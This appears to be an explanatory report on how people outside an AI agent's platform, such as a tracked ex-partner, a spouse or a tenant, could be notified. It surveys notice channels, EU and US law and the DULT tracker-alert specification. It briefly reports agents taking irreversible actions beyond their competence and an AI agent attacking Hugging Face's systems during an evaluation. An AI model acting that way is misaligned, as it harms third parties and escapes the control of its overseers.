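# Notifying people affected by an AI agent who do not use its platform

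## Why ordinary notices do not reach people outside the platform

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task. It can read email, search the web, fill in forms or query the app that controls a device, and it can repeat the work on a schedule unsupervised. An agent can also track someone's location, collect what they write online or change the settings of a door they use every day, even if that person has no dealings with the company that runs the agent. Such people are hard to notify because software companies send nearly all their messages through customer accounts.

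The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose instructions an agent acts. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word similarly, for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, as opposed to people whose interests it should take into account. Anthropic also counts itself among Claude's principals, but this report calls a company in that role the provider. The *provider* runs the agent and holds the principal's account. An *affected person* is someone whom the agent's task monitors, restricts or otherwise acts on, and an *outsider* is an affected person with no account, device or channel linked to the provider. A *notice* is a message or signal that tells an affected person what the agent is doing, for whom, and what they can do about it.

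Whether someone is an outsider depends on the company. A tenant may be a registered customer of the firm that made her smart lock but an outsider to the provider of her landlord's agent. Even a person who has an account with the provider gains little from it until the provider works out that the account belongs to the person involved in the task. Anthropic's examples of people who are not principals include the other party to a translated conversation and the other side in a negotiation. These people take part in the exchange, but many outsiders never come into contact with the agent.

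### The usual route of a notice

An agent's messages normally go to its user, as ChatGPT's monitoring tasks show. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can ask the system to check for a change and report when it finds one. The user chooses to receive notifications by push, email or both. If the task is about to send a message or change data in another service, it may pause and ask the user for approval. A user can also share a task through a link, but the user has to send that link, and the shared copy leaves out the user's name. The person whom the task concerns receives none of these messages unless that person is the user.

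People see in-app messages only if they sign in, and account emails go only to the address the customer registered. Push notifications also depend on a prior relationship. Google's *Best practices for FCM registration management* describes the process for Firebase Cloud Messaging, the company's push service. When someone first opens an app, the software registers that copy of the app and returns an installation ID, which the developer must include in any message to that device. Google considers a registration stale once the app has not connected for a month, and on Android it cancels the registration after 270 days of inactivity. Apple's *Configuring Remote Notification Support*, an archived guide for developers, describes a similar system in which a token identifies one app on one device. A provider that knows someone's name and phone number therefore cannot send a warning to their screen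 through these services unless they have installed and opened its app.

Apple's threat notifications come closest to what an outsider would need. Since 2021, Apple has warned people in more than 150 countries that someone appears to have targeted them with mercenary spyware, the expensive hacking tools that private firms develop for states. Apple relies on its own investigations, which the recipients did not request and the attackers did not agree to. It puts an alert on the target's iPhone, writes to the email addresses on their Apple Account and shows a banner when they sign in to that account on the web. Anyone who doubts the warning can sign in and look for the banner. Apple uses the account to identify whom to warn, contact them and prove that the warning is real. Apple can do none of this for someone who has never had an Apple Account.

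Makers of smart-home devices have faced the same problem for longer. Doorbells and cameras record visitors, neighbours and passers-by, yet *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) observes that companies write their privacy policies for owners and rarely explain what happens to other people's data. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reports a pervasive lack of consideration for bystanders across device types. Some of the remedies it proposes still depend on the account holder. The app would tell the owner at sign-up that it may collect data about guests, and could later remind the owner to delete it. The paper also recommends letting bystanders object or request deletion themselves, which would help only those who already know about the recording.

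### Four cases

In the *tag case*, someone hides a tracker, a small tag sold for finding keys and luggage, in an ex-partner's bag. The tracker's owner can view its location remotely, and the owner's AI agent reads that location and reports the ex-partner's movements.

In the *car case*, a married couple share a car. The car's app runs under the husband's login, and his agent reads the app and reports where his wife drives.

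In the *lock case*, a landlord's agent changes the hours at which a tenant's smart lock opens.

In the *profile case*, an agent compiles a daily report on a named person from that person's public posts. Scheduling such a task is a common product feature, and OpenAI lets even free users run a recurring task once a day. A given provider might still refuse the instruction.

The first three cases involve at least two companies, the device maker and the agent's provider, so a company other than the provider may be able to help. For example, the ex-partner's phone may detect the tag without the provider's involvement, under a specification that phone and tracker makers share. In the profile case, there is no device to detect, and the agent only reads.

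### Where each case breaks down

Any notice, whoever sends it, has to get through six steps.

1. *Noticing.* Somebody has to realise that the task affects a person other than the principal.
2. *Identifying.* They have to work out who that person is.
3. *Finding a channel.* They need an address, a device or some other means that reaches this person.
4. *Delivering safely.* The notice must not expose the recipient to harm, for instance because an abuser reads it first.
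5. *Being believed.* The recipient needs some reason to think that the notice is genuine.
6. *Allowing a reply.* The recipient must be able to ask questions, object and get the matter reviewed.

A customer's account handles most of these steps in advance, which is probably why companies seldom treat them as separate problems. For someone outside the platform, each step needs its own solution, and the four cases fail at different steps.

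In the tag case, notification fails because the harm goes unnoticed. The agent reads a named item and a series of coordinates, and a stolen suitcase would produce much the same data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between the company that hosts an agent's language model (the "vendor") and the people the agent harms. The vendor logs every call to the model against an account but cannot see the agent's tools or what the agent does in the outside world. The victim sees the effects but cannot tell which vendor or account is behind them. A provider that runs the tools as well as the model sees more, but in the tag case it still sees only coordinates. The ex-partner sees nothing, and so is worse off than most of the victims Chocron and colleagues have in mind, who at least receive the harassing messages or watch the traffic hit their servers.

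The agent itself may not flag the problem. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that each had a designated owner but dealt continually with other people, the agents took irreversible actions that affected users and showed no sign of recognizing that they had exceeded their competence. If the principal writes "tell me where she goes", the provider could notice that a person is involved but would still not have her name.

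In the profile case, the provider can notice that someone is affected, because the instruction contains a name, but it cannot reliably identify that person. Several people may share the name, and the agent may have mixed their posts together. If the provider wrote to the wrong one, it would alarm a stranger and disclose to them that someone is watching their namesake. If the principal has listed particular social media accounts, identification is much easier, and the provider could send those accounts a direct message. The main difficulty is then getting the recipient to believe it, since an unexpected message from an unfamiliar company about secret monitoring looks much like a scam.

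In the car case, the words "my wife" identify one person well enough, but the platform has no channel for reaching her. The login, the email address and the phone that receives the app's notifications all belong to the husband, so a notice sent by the usual route would leave his wife uninformed and tell him that somebody has noticed what he is doing. The car's screen might work instead, but the car maker would have to decide that, and the husband also drives the car, so he could see the notice too.

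The lock case goes furthest. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how to reach her, and a landlord with an ordinary reason for the change will probably announce the new hours. The tenant can test the announcement by trying the door. The process fails at the reply. The schedule sits in the landlord's account, where the tenant can neither read the instruction nor suspend it, and she has no reference number to quote to the provider if she complains. (A landlord who is trying to force a tenant out may tell her nothing, and then the case fails earlier, for want of a channel that does not depend on him.)

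Even organisations with technical staff can have trouble contacting the company responsible for an agent. In 2026 an AI agent attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Chocron and colleagues recount, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. Nobody attributed the attack to OpenAI's agent until the two investigations connected. The traffic had given Hugging Face no standard way to identify the responsible company and ask it to intervene.

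They propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive content where the agent will read it and then ask the vendor to search its logs for that content within a narrow period. This could work in the profile case, where an unusual phrase in a public post would enter the agent's input. It is much harder to see how it would work for a tag that reports only coordinates. In either case, someone must first suspect that an agent is at work, and the purpose of a notice is to raise that suspicion.

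### What public documents on agents record

Researchers have begun to treat people outside the account as a separate problem. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. One question it left open was whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) starts from legal transparency duties and describes identifying and notifying everyone affected by an enterprise agent with broad tool access as a "non-trivial engineering and governance challenge". Its examples are the recipient of an agent's email, the audience for an agent's post and a person whose account an agent modifies. These people can all see something that could carry a disclosure, or at least a change they might notice, whereas the people in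 the tag and profile cases have neither.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, August 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how builders handle the issue. It audits 63 public documents that describe systems able to act, of which 46 are research papers and 17 are other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents detailed enough to show how a system runs, and they call the sample rich in visibility rather than representative. For each document, one main coder recorded whether a given function was present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. A function counted as present only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise what it does.

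| What the document describes | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A route for challenging an action and obtaining review | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly showed that an agent affects people other than its user, but only one clearly described how anyone could challenge what an agent had done. That one was a general framework for designing contestable AI, not a document about running agents.

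The evidence on notice to third parties is thinner than these figures might suggest, because the coding scheme had no field for it. Shi and DiFranzo instead offer a judgement from their reading. They write that visible effects on third parties "rarely" led to notice, or to an identifier that an outsider could use to point to the action in question. A document could acknowledge that an agent affects customers, coworkers or outside services and still not mention notification when describing how the system operates. They explain that notice comes before any right of appeal because, without a notice and an identifier, the affected person cannot find the complaints process.

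The audit covers only what the public can see, as Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge. A company may have controls that it does not publish, or may handle complaints through support staff and terms of service that the sample did not capture. Most of the sample consists of research papers, which usually aren't written to explain how to complain. No independent second coder checked the judgements, and people could disagree about whether to label something "partial" or "unclear". The three chains of action that Shi and DiFranzo trace in detail concern software repositories, office work in a browser, and retail or airline service. A traveller whose booking someone else's agent has changed is in much the same position as the tenant in the lock case, but the audit provides less evidence about agents whose whole task is to watch someone.

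Their recommendations describe, in effect, what a usable notice should contain. The affected person should see the action that involved them, the claimed basis for it, the provider responsible and the remedy, without having to read the full log or the principal's original instructions. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that a correction route can shut people out if it presupposes technical expertise, fluency in the dominant language or access to the principal's interface. Requiring an account with the provider can also shut them out.

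## What the law says outsiders must be told

Shi and DiFranzo recommend a list of contents for a notice, from the provider's identity to the available remedy, that overlaps heavily with one the European Union adopted in 2016. But neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule that people must be told when an agent acts on them. An outsider's right to notice depends on laws written for databases, telephone calls and workplaces, and more recently for chatbots.

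### When the data came from somebody else

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 applies when the data came from anywhere else, such as a public web page or another company's app. An agent usually gets data about outsiders from these other sources.

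Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the controller to tell the person its identity and contact details, what kinds of data it holds, why and on what legal basis it is using them, and who will receive them. The controller must also say how long it will keep the data, where it got them and whether that source was public. It must inform the person of their rights to see, correct or erase the data, to object, and to complain to a regulator. If it takes significant decisions by purely automated means, it must explain the logic and the likely consequences.

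The controller must provide all this within a reasonable period, and within a month at most. The deadline is earlier if the controller uses the data to contact the person or plans to pass the data to somebody else. In the first case it must provide the information in its first message to the person, and in the second, by the time it first passes the data on. For example, if a recruitment firm's agent compiles a candidate's profile from public posts and sends it to a client the same afternoon, the firm must inform the candidate by the time the profile is sent.

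Article 14's broadest exception applies where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The text mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular, so a business that merely finds notices expensive has a weaker case. A controller that relies on this exception must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information, much as data-breach laws allow a substitute notice. The same clause also lets a controller withhold notice if it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. This excuses only the failure to notify, so someone who used it to justify secretly watching another person would still need a legal basis for the watching.

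Article 11 of the GDPR also exempts a controller that has no need to identify someone from having to gather extra data solely to comply with the regulation. A company that sees only a tracker's coordinates could therefore argue that it need not find out whose movements they show.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider "Digital Omnibus" package. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written after that, reports that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

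### The household exemption

These duties do not apply to an individual who uses personal data for a purely personal or household activity. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* (gdpr-info.eu) describes such activity as having no connection to professional or commercial life. Its examples include private correspondence, address books and social networking.

A husband whose agent reports where his wife drives has a fair claim to this exemption, because he is a private person acting within his own marriage and nobody is paying him. But the exemption covers only "purely" domestic activity. In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a home security camera fell outside it because the camera also filmed a public footpath. Using an agent to follow someone around town seems at least as far from purely domestic activity, and the claim is weaker still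 for a man tracking an ex-partner who no longer shares his household. Even if the exemption did not apply, the husband would be the one required to inform his wife, and he is the person least likely to do so.

The recital adds that the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that supply the means for personal or household activities. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf, and Article 14 binds only controllers. The recital does not settle whether an agent's provider is a controller or a processor. If the provider uses the wife's location only to follow the husband's instructions, it can argue that it is a processor and owes her no notice, although it must still keep the data secure. If it also uses the data for its own ends, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use and Article 14 applies, subject to the exceptions.

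### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. For an agent, this is usually the company that runs it. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Four of the act's duties concern outsiders.

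| Provision | Who must tell whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | Employers tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | No |
| Article 26(11) | Deployers tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them | No |
| Article 50(1) | Providers design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
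| Article 50(3) | Deployers tell people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

The two duties in Article 26 were also due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of the products they belong to. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys a monitoring agent in 2026 and keeps it unaltered may therefore never owe its staff this notice.

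Article 50(1) is the main duty now in force, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret it broadly for agents. Under the guidelines, an agent that books, negotiates or handles correspondence must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and the article itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, so the requirement to disclose whom the agent acts for is more open to challenge.

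Article 50(1) binds the provider, so it still applies when a customer uses the system for personal purposes. If a jealous spouse's agent phones a hotel to ask about a guest, it must disclose that it is an AI. But the duty depends on interaction, which the Commission defines as a two-way exchange. This excludes systems that only collect data passively, transcription tools and AI-enabled search. Article 50(3) comes closer to what an outsider needs because it applies even when people are only exposed to a system. But it covers only two kinds of system, and it binds deployers, which excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity.

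Article 2 of the act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists affected persons in the Union among those to whom the act applies, but being listed does not entitle anyone to be notified. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls notifying everyone affected a serious engineering and governance challenge, and helps explain why a broader duty would be difficult to meet. Most agents share one basic design, so which laws apply depends mainly on where the agent works, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and one that processes invoices may become so if it starts to assess creditworthiness. Agents also choose many intermediate steps without asking anyone, so the provider cannot know in advance exactly whom a task will affect.

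The paper proposes that the provider's first compliance task be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Such an inventory can list kinds of people, such as applicants or suppliers, before release, but a notice has to reach specific individuals. The Commission's rule partly solves this problem, because nobody has to list people beforehand if the agent identifies itself to everyone it interacts with. The rule does not help affected people with whom the agent never interacts.

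### Recording conversations in the United States

U.S. federal wiretap law generally allows recording if one party to the conversation consents. But California and several other states require everyone's consent, so using an AI meeting recorder there requires the consent of participants who never signed up for it.

The leading test case concerns Otter.ai, whose notetaking software joins, records and transcribes video meetings. Justin Brewer, who brought the first suit, had no Otter account but joined a Zoom call where the notetaker was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. Otter's privacy policy made customers responsible for getting consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs object that few participants see that policy.

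On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to go ahead, under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the federal Wiretap Act and an Illinois law on biometric data. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter had argued that it was just the host's recording tool. Courts in California have accepted that defence from software companies that act only as an extension of their client. But the complaint alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to improve its own models, which would make it an outside eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge found this allegation plausible enough to proceed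 and did not decide whether it was true. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* describes the ruling less carefully, as a finding that Otter is an eavesdropper.

The distinction is close to the one the GDPR draws between processors and controllers. In both systems, a company that uses an outsider's data for its own purposes has a harder time claiming to be its customer's tool. But outsiders can seldom see what a company does with a recording, and the California claims also require some detail about what was said. Under the section that protects confidential communications, a plaintiff who described a call with a medical professional about personal medical information met the test, but two others who called their conversations only "private" or "sensitive" did not.

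Other rulings have reached different results. In August 2025 the same federal district let a customer sue ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled her call to a Domino's restaurant (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). In January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a federal wiretap claim against a dental company and its call platform, RingCentral (Holland & Knight, 2026). In October, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) found that plaintiffs were still bringing such claims against voice agents, notetakers and built-in assistants.

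Illinois has a stricter rule for voiceprints, the measurements that identify a speaker by voice. A company must notify the speaker and get written consent before collecting one, even if the speaker is not a customer. Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*, puts the statutory damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

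### How recorders and callers announce themselves

Many recorders show a pop-up on the call or add a name to the list of participants. Everyone on the call can see these, including people without an account. This gives them a chance to object or leave, and it helps the company argue that those who stayed had agreed. But the notices usually leave out much of what Article 14 would require, such as who will receive the transcript or whether the company will train on it.

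Granola, a rival notetaker, does not announce itself by default. It captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant joins the call. Mondaq's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, And The Consent Problem* describes two optional notices, a chat message and a video watermark, both switched off by default. Plaintiffs in a class action filed in July 2026 quote the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola says it does not save audio, but the plaintiffs object that it transcribes people who have not consented. Their federal claims could fail if one party's consent is enough.

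The Commission's guidelines suggest that an AI caller say it is an AI at the start of the call and, where appropriate, remind the recipient during longer calls. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions. The guidelines also mention verifiable credentials, which could let a recipient check an agent's identity rather than rely on what the agent says.

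All these announcements reach only the people on the call. If the participants discuss an absent colleague, she does not hear them, even though the transcript may contain more about her than about anyone present.

### Workplaces and automated decisions

Some American states have long required employers to disclose electronic monitoring, whether or not it involves AI. New York employers that monitor staff email, telephone or internet use must give written notice on hiring, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. Delaware lets employers choose between a notice each day the employee uses the company's email or internet and a single notice that the employee acknowledges. These duties are fairly easy to meet, because an employer knows its staff and can reach them. Employees may have no relationship with the company that runs the monitoring agent, but their employer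 can notify them on that company's behalf as well as its own. Neither law requires employers to notify the people who write to their employees.

Colorado instead tied notice to the decision. Under its 2024 AI law, a business using a high-risk system for a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a home, would have to tell the person beforehand and explain an unfavourable result. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and continued to debate its terms, so the 2024 text is safer to read as a model than as a statement of current duties. The model helps outsiders because notice depends on what happens to the person, not on whether she interacts with the system, but it does not cover monitoring that leads to no decision.

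### What agency law protects

Courts have developed rules about what human agents should tell the people they deal with, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies those rules to online commerce. If a human agent discloses the principal, meaning the person it represents, and has authority to act, the contract is between the principal and the third party. If the agent conceals the principal, the third party can hold the agent responsible, because it knew of no one else in the deal. An agent who doesn't want to pay for the principal's purchases therefore has a good reason to say whom it represents.

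That incentive doesn't work on software, which has no money and cannot be sued. Riedl and Desai think existing payment systems solve much of this problem, since a seller usually asks for a card or an account before completing a sale. The problem remains when an agent can make promises before anyone checks who is behind it. One of their examples is a bot that books restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to pursue. They propose that developers train agents to disclose their principal as part of being honest, and suggest that courts may one day hold developers liable for failing to do so.

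The Commission's demand that agents name the person they act for would give people in Europe similar information. But a third party in agency law is someone who deals with the agent. The rules exist to help that person decide whether to do business and know whom to sue if the deal goes wrong. A woman whose movements an agent reads from a tag has made no deal, so these rules give her no right to learn whom the agent acts for.

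### The four cases under these rules

In the tag case, the ex-partner may not be owed any notice. The man tracking her can claim the household exemption, though *Ryneš* gives her an argument against it. The provider can argue that it is only a processor or that it does not need to know whose coordinates it holds. The agent never interacts with her, and recording laws protect conversations, not locations. The tracking may still break stalking or harassment laws, but those laws punish the man and do not require anyone to warn her.

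The wife in the car case is in much the same position with respect to the agent, and her husband's claim to the exemption is stronger because they share a household. Her one advantage is that the car maker collects location data for its own business and is probably a controller, so it owes drivers an explanation of what it collects. But a general statement that the owner can see the car's location might satisfy that duty without revealing that her husband has an agent checking it every evening.

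If the landlord in the lock case lets the property commercially, the GDPR's household exemption does not cover him, and he must tell the tenant how he uses her data, including the lock's record of her comings and goings. If the agent decides when to restrict her access, she could argue that this is a significant automated decision and that he must explain its logic. That argument fails if he chose the hours and the agent only entered them. The AI Act adds little. Annex III does not list private renting, and the Commission gives facial-recognition door controls as an example of a system that does not interact with people. An agent that emails her the new hours would have to identify itself, but one that changes the lock without messaging her probably would not. A law like Colorado's might help her if the change altered the terms of her housing and the agent had a substantial part in the decision.

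In the profile case, the duty to notify the woman depends on who asked for the report. A recruiter in the EU must normally tell her within a month and say that the information came from public sources. A former boyfriend who orders an identical report for his own use can claim the household exemption, and the recital on that exemption lists social networking as an example. The AI Act requires neither of them to tell her, because the agent only reads her posts. American recording and monitoring laws do not help her either, because she published the posts herself and nobody intercepted a conversation.

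## How a location tracker announces itself to a stranger's phone

The ex-partner in the tag case may have no legal right to a notice, but her phone can warn her. The tag in her bag sends out a Bluetooth signal, and since 2024 both iPhones and Android phones have been able to alert their users when an unknown tracker seems to be travelling with them. The alert works even if she has no account with the tag's maker and the maker does not know who she is.

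### How a finding network works

Most small trackers have no satellite receiver or internet connection, so they depend on a *finding network*, which consists of other people's phones and a server. The tracker broadcasts a short Bluetooth message every few seconds. When a passing phone picks up the message, it automatically uploads its own location to the server. The owner's app then retrieves the tracker's last reported location. In the tag case, the reporting phones belong to commuters, shop staff, and possibly the ex-partner herself.

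*Finding Tracking Tags* (Fossaceca and Rescorla, 2025) describes a design, based on academic work on existing trackers, that prevents the company running the server from following every tag, as it could in a careless design. During setup, the tag and the owner's phone establish a secret key, SK. For each period *i*, perhaps an hour long, SK yields a private key X*ᵢ* and a matching public key Y*ᵢ*. The tag broadcasts Y*ᵢ*, and a passing phone uses it to encrypt the phone's own location, then uploads the result to the server, labelled with Y*ᵢ*. To find the tag, the owner's phone works out the same pair of keys from SK, asks the server for everything filed under Y*ᵢ* and decrypts it with X*ᵢ*. The server holds only encrypted locations, and nobody without SK can tell that keys from two different periods belong to one tag.

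Fossaceca and Rescorla warn that their design is unfinished and has had almost no security analysis. Manufacturers' proprietary systems vary in how well they protect privacy. But where a network encrypts locations in this way, its operator cannot see that a tag spends every night at an address other than its owner's, so it cannot know to warn the woman who lives there. Her phone, however, can detect that the same tag is still nearby after she has crossed town.

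### From separate alerts to a shared specification

A phone can warn its owner about a stranger's tracker only if it recognises the tracker's signal, and for several years that depended on who had made the phone and who had made the tracker. Apple built warnings about unknown AirTags into the iPhone, but 9to5Mac reported in 2023 that other tracker makers, such as Tile, could not use the feature. For Android users, Apple offered an app called Tracker Detect, but it scanned only when the user started a scan, so it helped only people who already suspected they were being tracked.

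Daily Hornet's *AirTag Lawsuit Filed by Woman Who Were Stalked by Ex-Partners* describes a lawsuit filed against Apple in Michigan in August 2026. One plaintiff says that she left an abusive relationship and moved to a new apartment in March 2023, and that her ex-partner appeared at the door the same day. She says she found an AirTag under the back seat of her car two weeks later. Her Android phone had given no warning, and she learned of the tag only because her niece's iPhone displayed an alert. The other plaintiff says that her own iPhone failed to warn her about an AirTag in July 2026, so even a compatible phone may not alert its owner.

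In May 2023 Apple and Google proposed a common specification for unwanted tracking alerts. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, as an *Internet-Draft*, a working document open to comment. The companies planned to release the alerts by the end of that year, but Google did not announce the launch until 13 May 2024. Apple included the alerts in iOS 17.5, and Google brought them to phones running Android 6.0 or later. MacDailyNews' *Apple and Google deliver support for unwanted tracking alerts* (2024) quotes the alert as "[Item] Found Moving With You", which appears whichever platform the tag is paired with.

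By then the IETF had set up a group, Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT), to turn the proposal into a standard. Danyliw (2024) announced its formation on 1 March in *WG Action*. Under its charter, in the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, the group is to produce a protocol between trackers and nearby devices, a baseline algorithm for deciding when tracking is unwanted, and guidance for the makers of tags and phones. The guidance has to consider people who own no device that can run the detection. It also has to include ways for tag-finding networks to identify rule-breaking tags and refuse to locate them. Dealings between manufacturers and the police are outside the group's remit.

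The charter commits DULT to working with experts on gender-based violence throughout, and some of them hold formal positions in the group. Jessie Lowell, of the National Network to End Domestic Violence in the United States, wrote the group's threat model with two others. It describes who might misuse trackers and how, and what the protocol should withstand. Erica Olsen, one of DULT's two chairs, had the same employer as Lowell when the group was deciding whether to adopt the document, so the other chair, Sean Turner, ran that decision alone, as he recorded in the IETF's *Draft DULT Threat Model* (2024).

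### What the tag broadcasts

DULT has not finished its own protocol, so the fullest account of the rules is still the one that Apple and Google maintain. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026) set out the latest version in June. Its rules are required for trackers that are small and hard to find, but only recommended for easily discoverable ones, such as a bicycle with built-in tracking. A tracker counts as easily discoverable if it is more than 30 cm long, larger than 18 by 13 cm in two of its dimensions, or larger than 250 cubic centimetres.

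The current *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) includes a definition that reverses this by requiring easily discoverable trackers to comply. This is almost certainly a mistake, since its scope section covers trackers that are small and not easily discoverable.

Each message that a tag broadcasts has the following layout.

| Bytes | Content | Use | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Bluetooth address | Lets a phone recognise the same tag again, for a limited time | Yes |
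| 6–8 | Flags | General Bluetooth settings | No |
| 9–12 | Service data, with the code 0xFCB2 | Marks the sender as a location tracker | Yes |
| 13 | Network ID | Shows which finding network the tag belongs to | Yes |
| 14 | Near-owner bit, plus seven reserved bits | Shows whether the owner is close by | Yes |
| 15–36 | Manufacturer's own data | Varies | No |

All compliant tags send the same code in bytes 9 to 12, so a phone can search for it without knowing who made the tag. This addresses the problem that left the Android user in Michigan without a warning. The phone uses the network ID in byte 13, which is 1 for Apple, 2 for Google, 3 for Samsung and 4 for Amazon, to determine which company's server to query about the product. The required parts take up 12 bytes and don't include the owner's name or the tag's serial number.

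A tag sets its near-owner bit to 1 when it is close to one of its owner's devices (*near-owner mode*) and to 0 when it is away from all of them (*separated mode*). The bit prevents many pointless alerts. On a train, for example, most trackers within range are on other passengers' keys and suitcases. In near-owner mode, the tag may stop sending the message that contains the bit. In separated mode, it must send the message whenever the owner can view its location or could have done so in the past 24 hours, so that a tag that reports only occasionally does not go silent between reports.

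Phones also need to recognise their own users' tags. If someone switches off Bluetooth on her phone, the tag on her keys may enter separated mode while it is still in her pocket. Ledvina and colleagues therefore require the owner's phone to be able to predict the tag's address, for instance by computing it from a shared key and the approximate time. They reject one standard type of Bluetooth address because only three of its six bytes depend on the key. That allows only about 16.8 million values, so a phone could occasionally mistake a stranger's tag for its user's own and suppress a warning it should have given.

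### When the signal changes

Ledvina and colleagues prefer that a tag switch to separated mode once it has been physically apart from its owner's device for more than 30 minutes. They also accept a looser rule, under which the tag waits until the owner has received a new location after the 30 minutes are up. Under that rule, a tracker with its own GPS and mobile connection could send its owner at least one position before its signal showed that it was separated. Ordinary tags have less opportunity to do this under DULT's design, because Fossaceca and Rescorla forbid phones to report tags that are in near-owner mode. The owner therefore starts receiving an ordinary tag's location at about the same time as a stranger's phone can start detecting the tag.

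The tag changes its address every 15 minutes in near-owner mode, every 24 hours in separated mode, and whenever it switches between the two. Any other data in the message that could identify the tag must change at the same time. If the address stayed the same, anyone with a few Bluetooth receivers around a city could track an owner by the tag on her keys. But a phone detects that a tag is following its user by seeing the same address repeatedly, and a tag that changed its address every 15 minutes would look like 96 different tags in a day. The specification therefore prioritizes the owner's privacy while the owner is nearby and detection once the tag is alone.

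Critics have objected that the slow rotation makes it easier to track people through their own tags. Delano and colleagues point to a possible solution from Eldridge and colleagues, who use secret sharing so that a phone can recognise a tag only after collecting enough of its messages. This might protect owners without weakening detection, but each broadcast needed two Bluetooth messages instead of one.

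The specification also limits the gap between broadcasts to 4 seconds and recommends 2 seconds or less. A tag therefore sends at least 900 messages an hour, and a separated tag sends at least 21,600 before it changes its address. Phones save power by listening for Bluetooth signals only part of the time, so frequent broadcasts make it more likely that some arrive while a phone is listening.

Suppose the man in the tag case slips the tag into his ex-partner's bag when they meet on a Monday morning. He leaves with his phone at 9:00 and does not come near her again. If the tag follows the preferred 30-minute rule and has a motion detector, the following happens.

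| Time | What the tag does | What this means for her |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before 9:00 | Near-owner mode, new address every 15 minutes | Her phone has no reason to warn her |
| 9:00 to 9:30 | The same, although he has left | Still no warning |
| Just after 9:30 | Sets the near-owner bit to 0 and takes a new address | Her phone can start to collect sightings |
| Monday 9:30 to Tuesday 9:30 | Broadcasts under one address, at least every 4 seconds | An alert can appear once her phone has enough evidence |
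| At a random time between Monday 17:30 and Tuesday 9:30 | Turns on its motion detector | The tag makes a sound when she next moves the bag |
| Tuesday 9:30 | Takes another address | Her phone has to connect the two addresses or start again |

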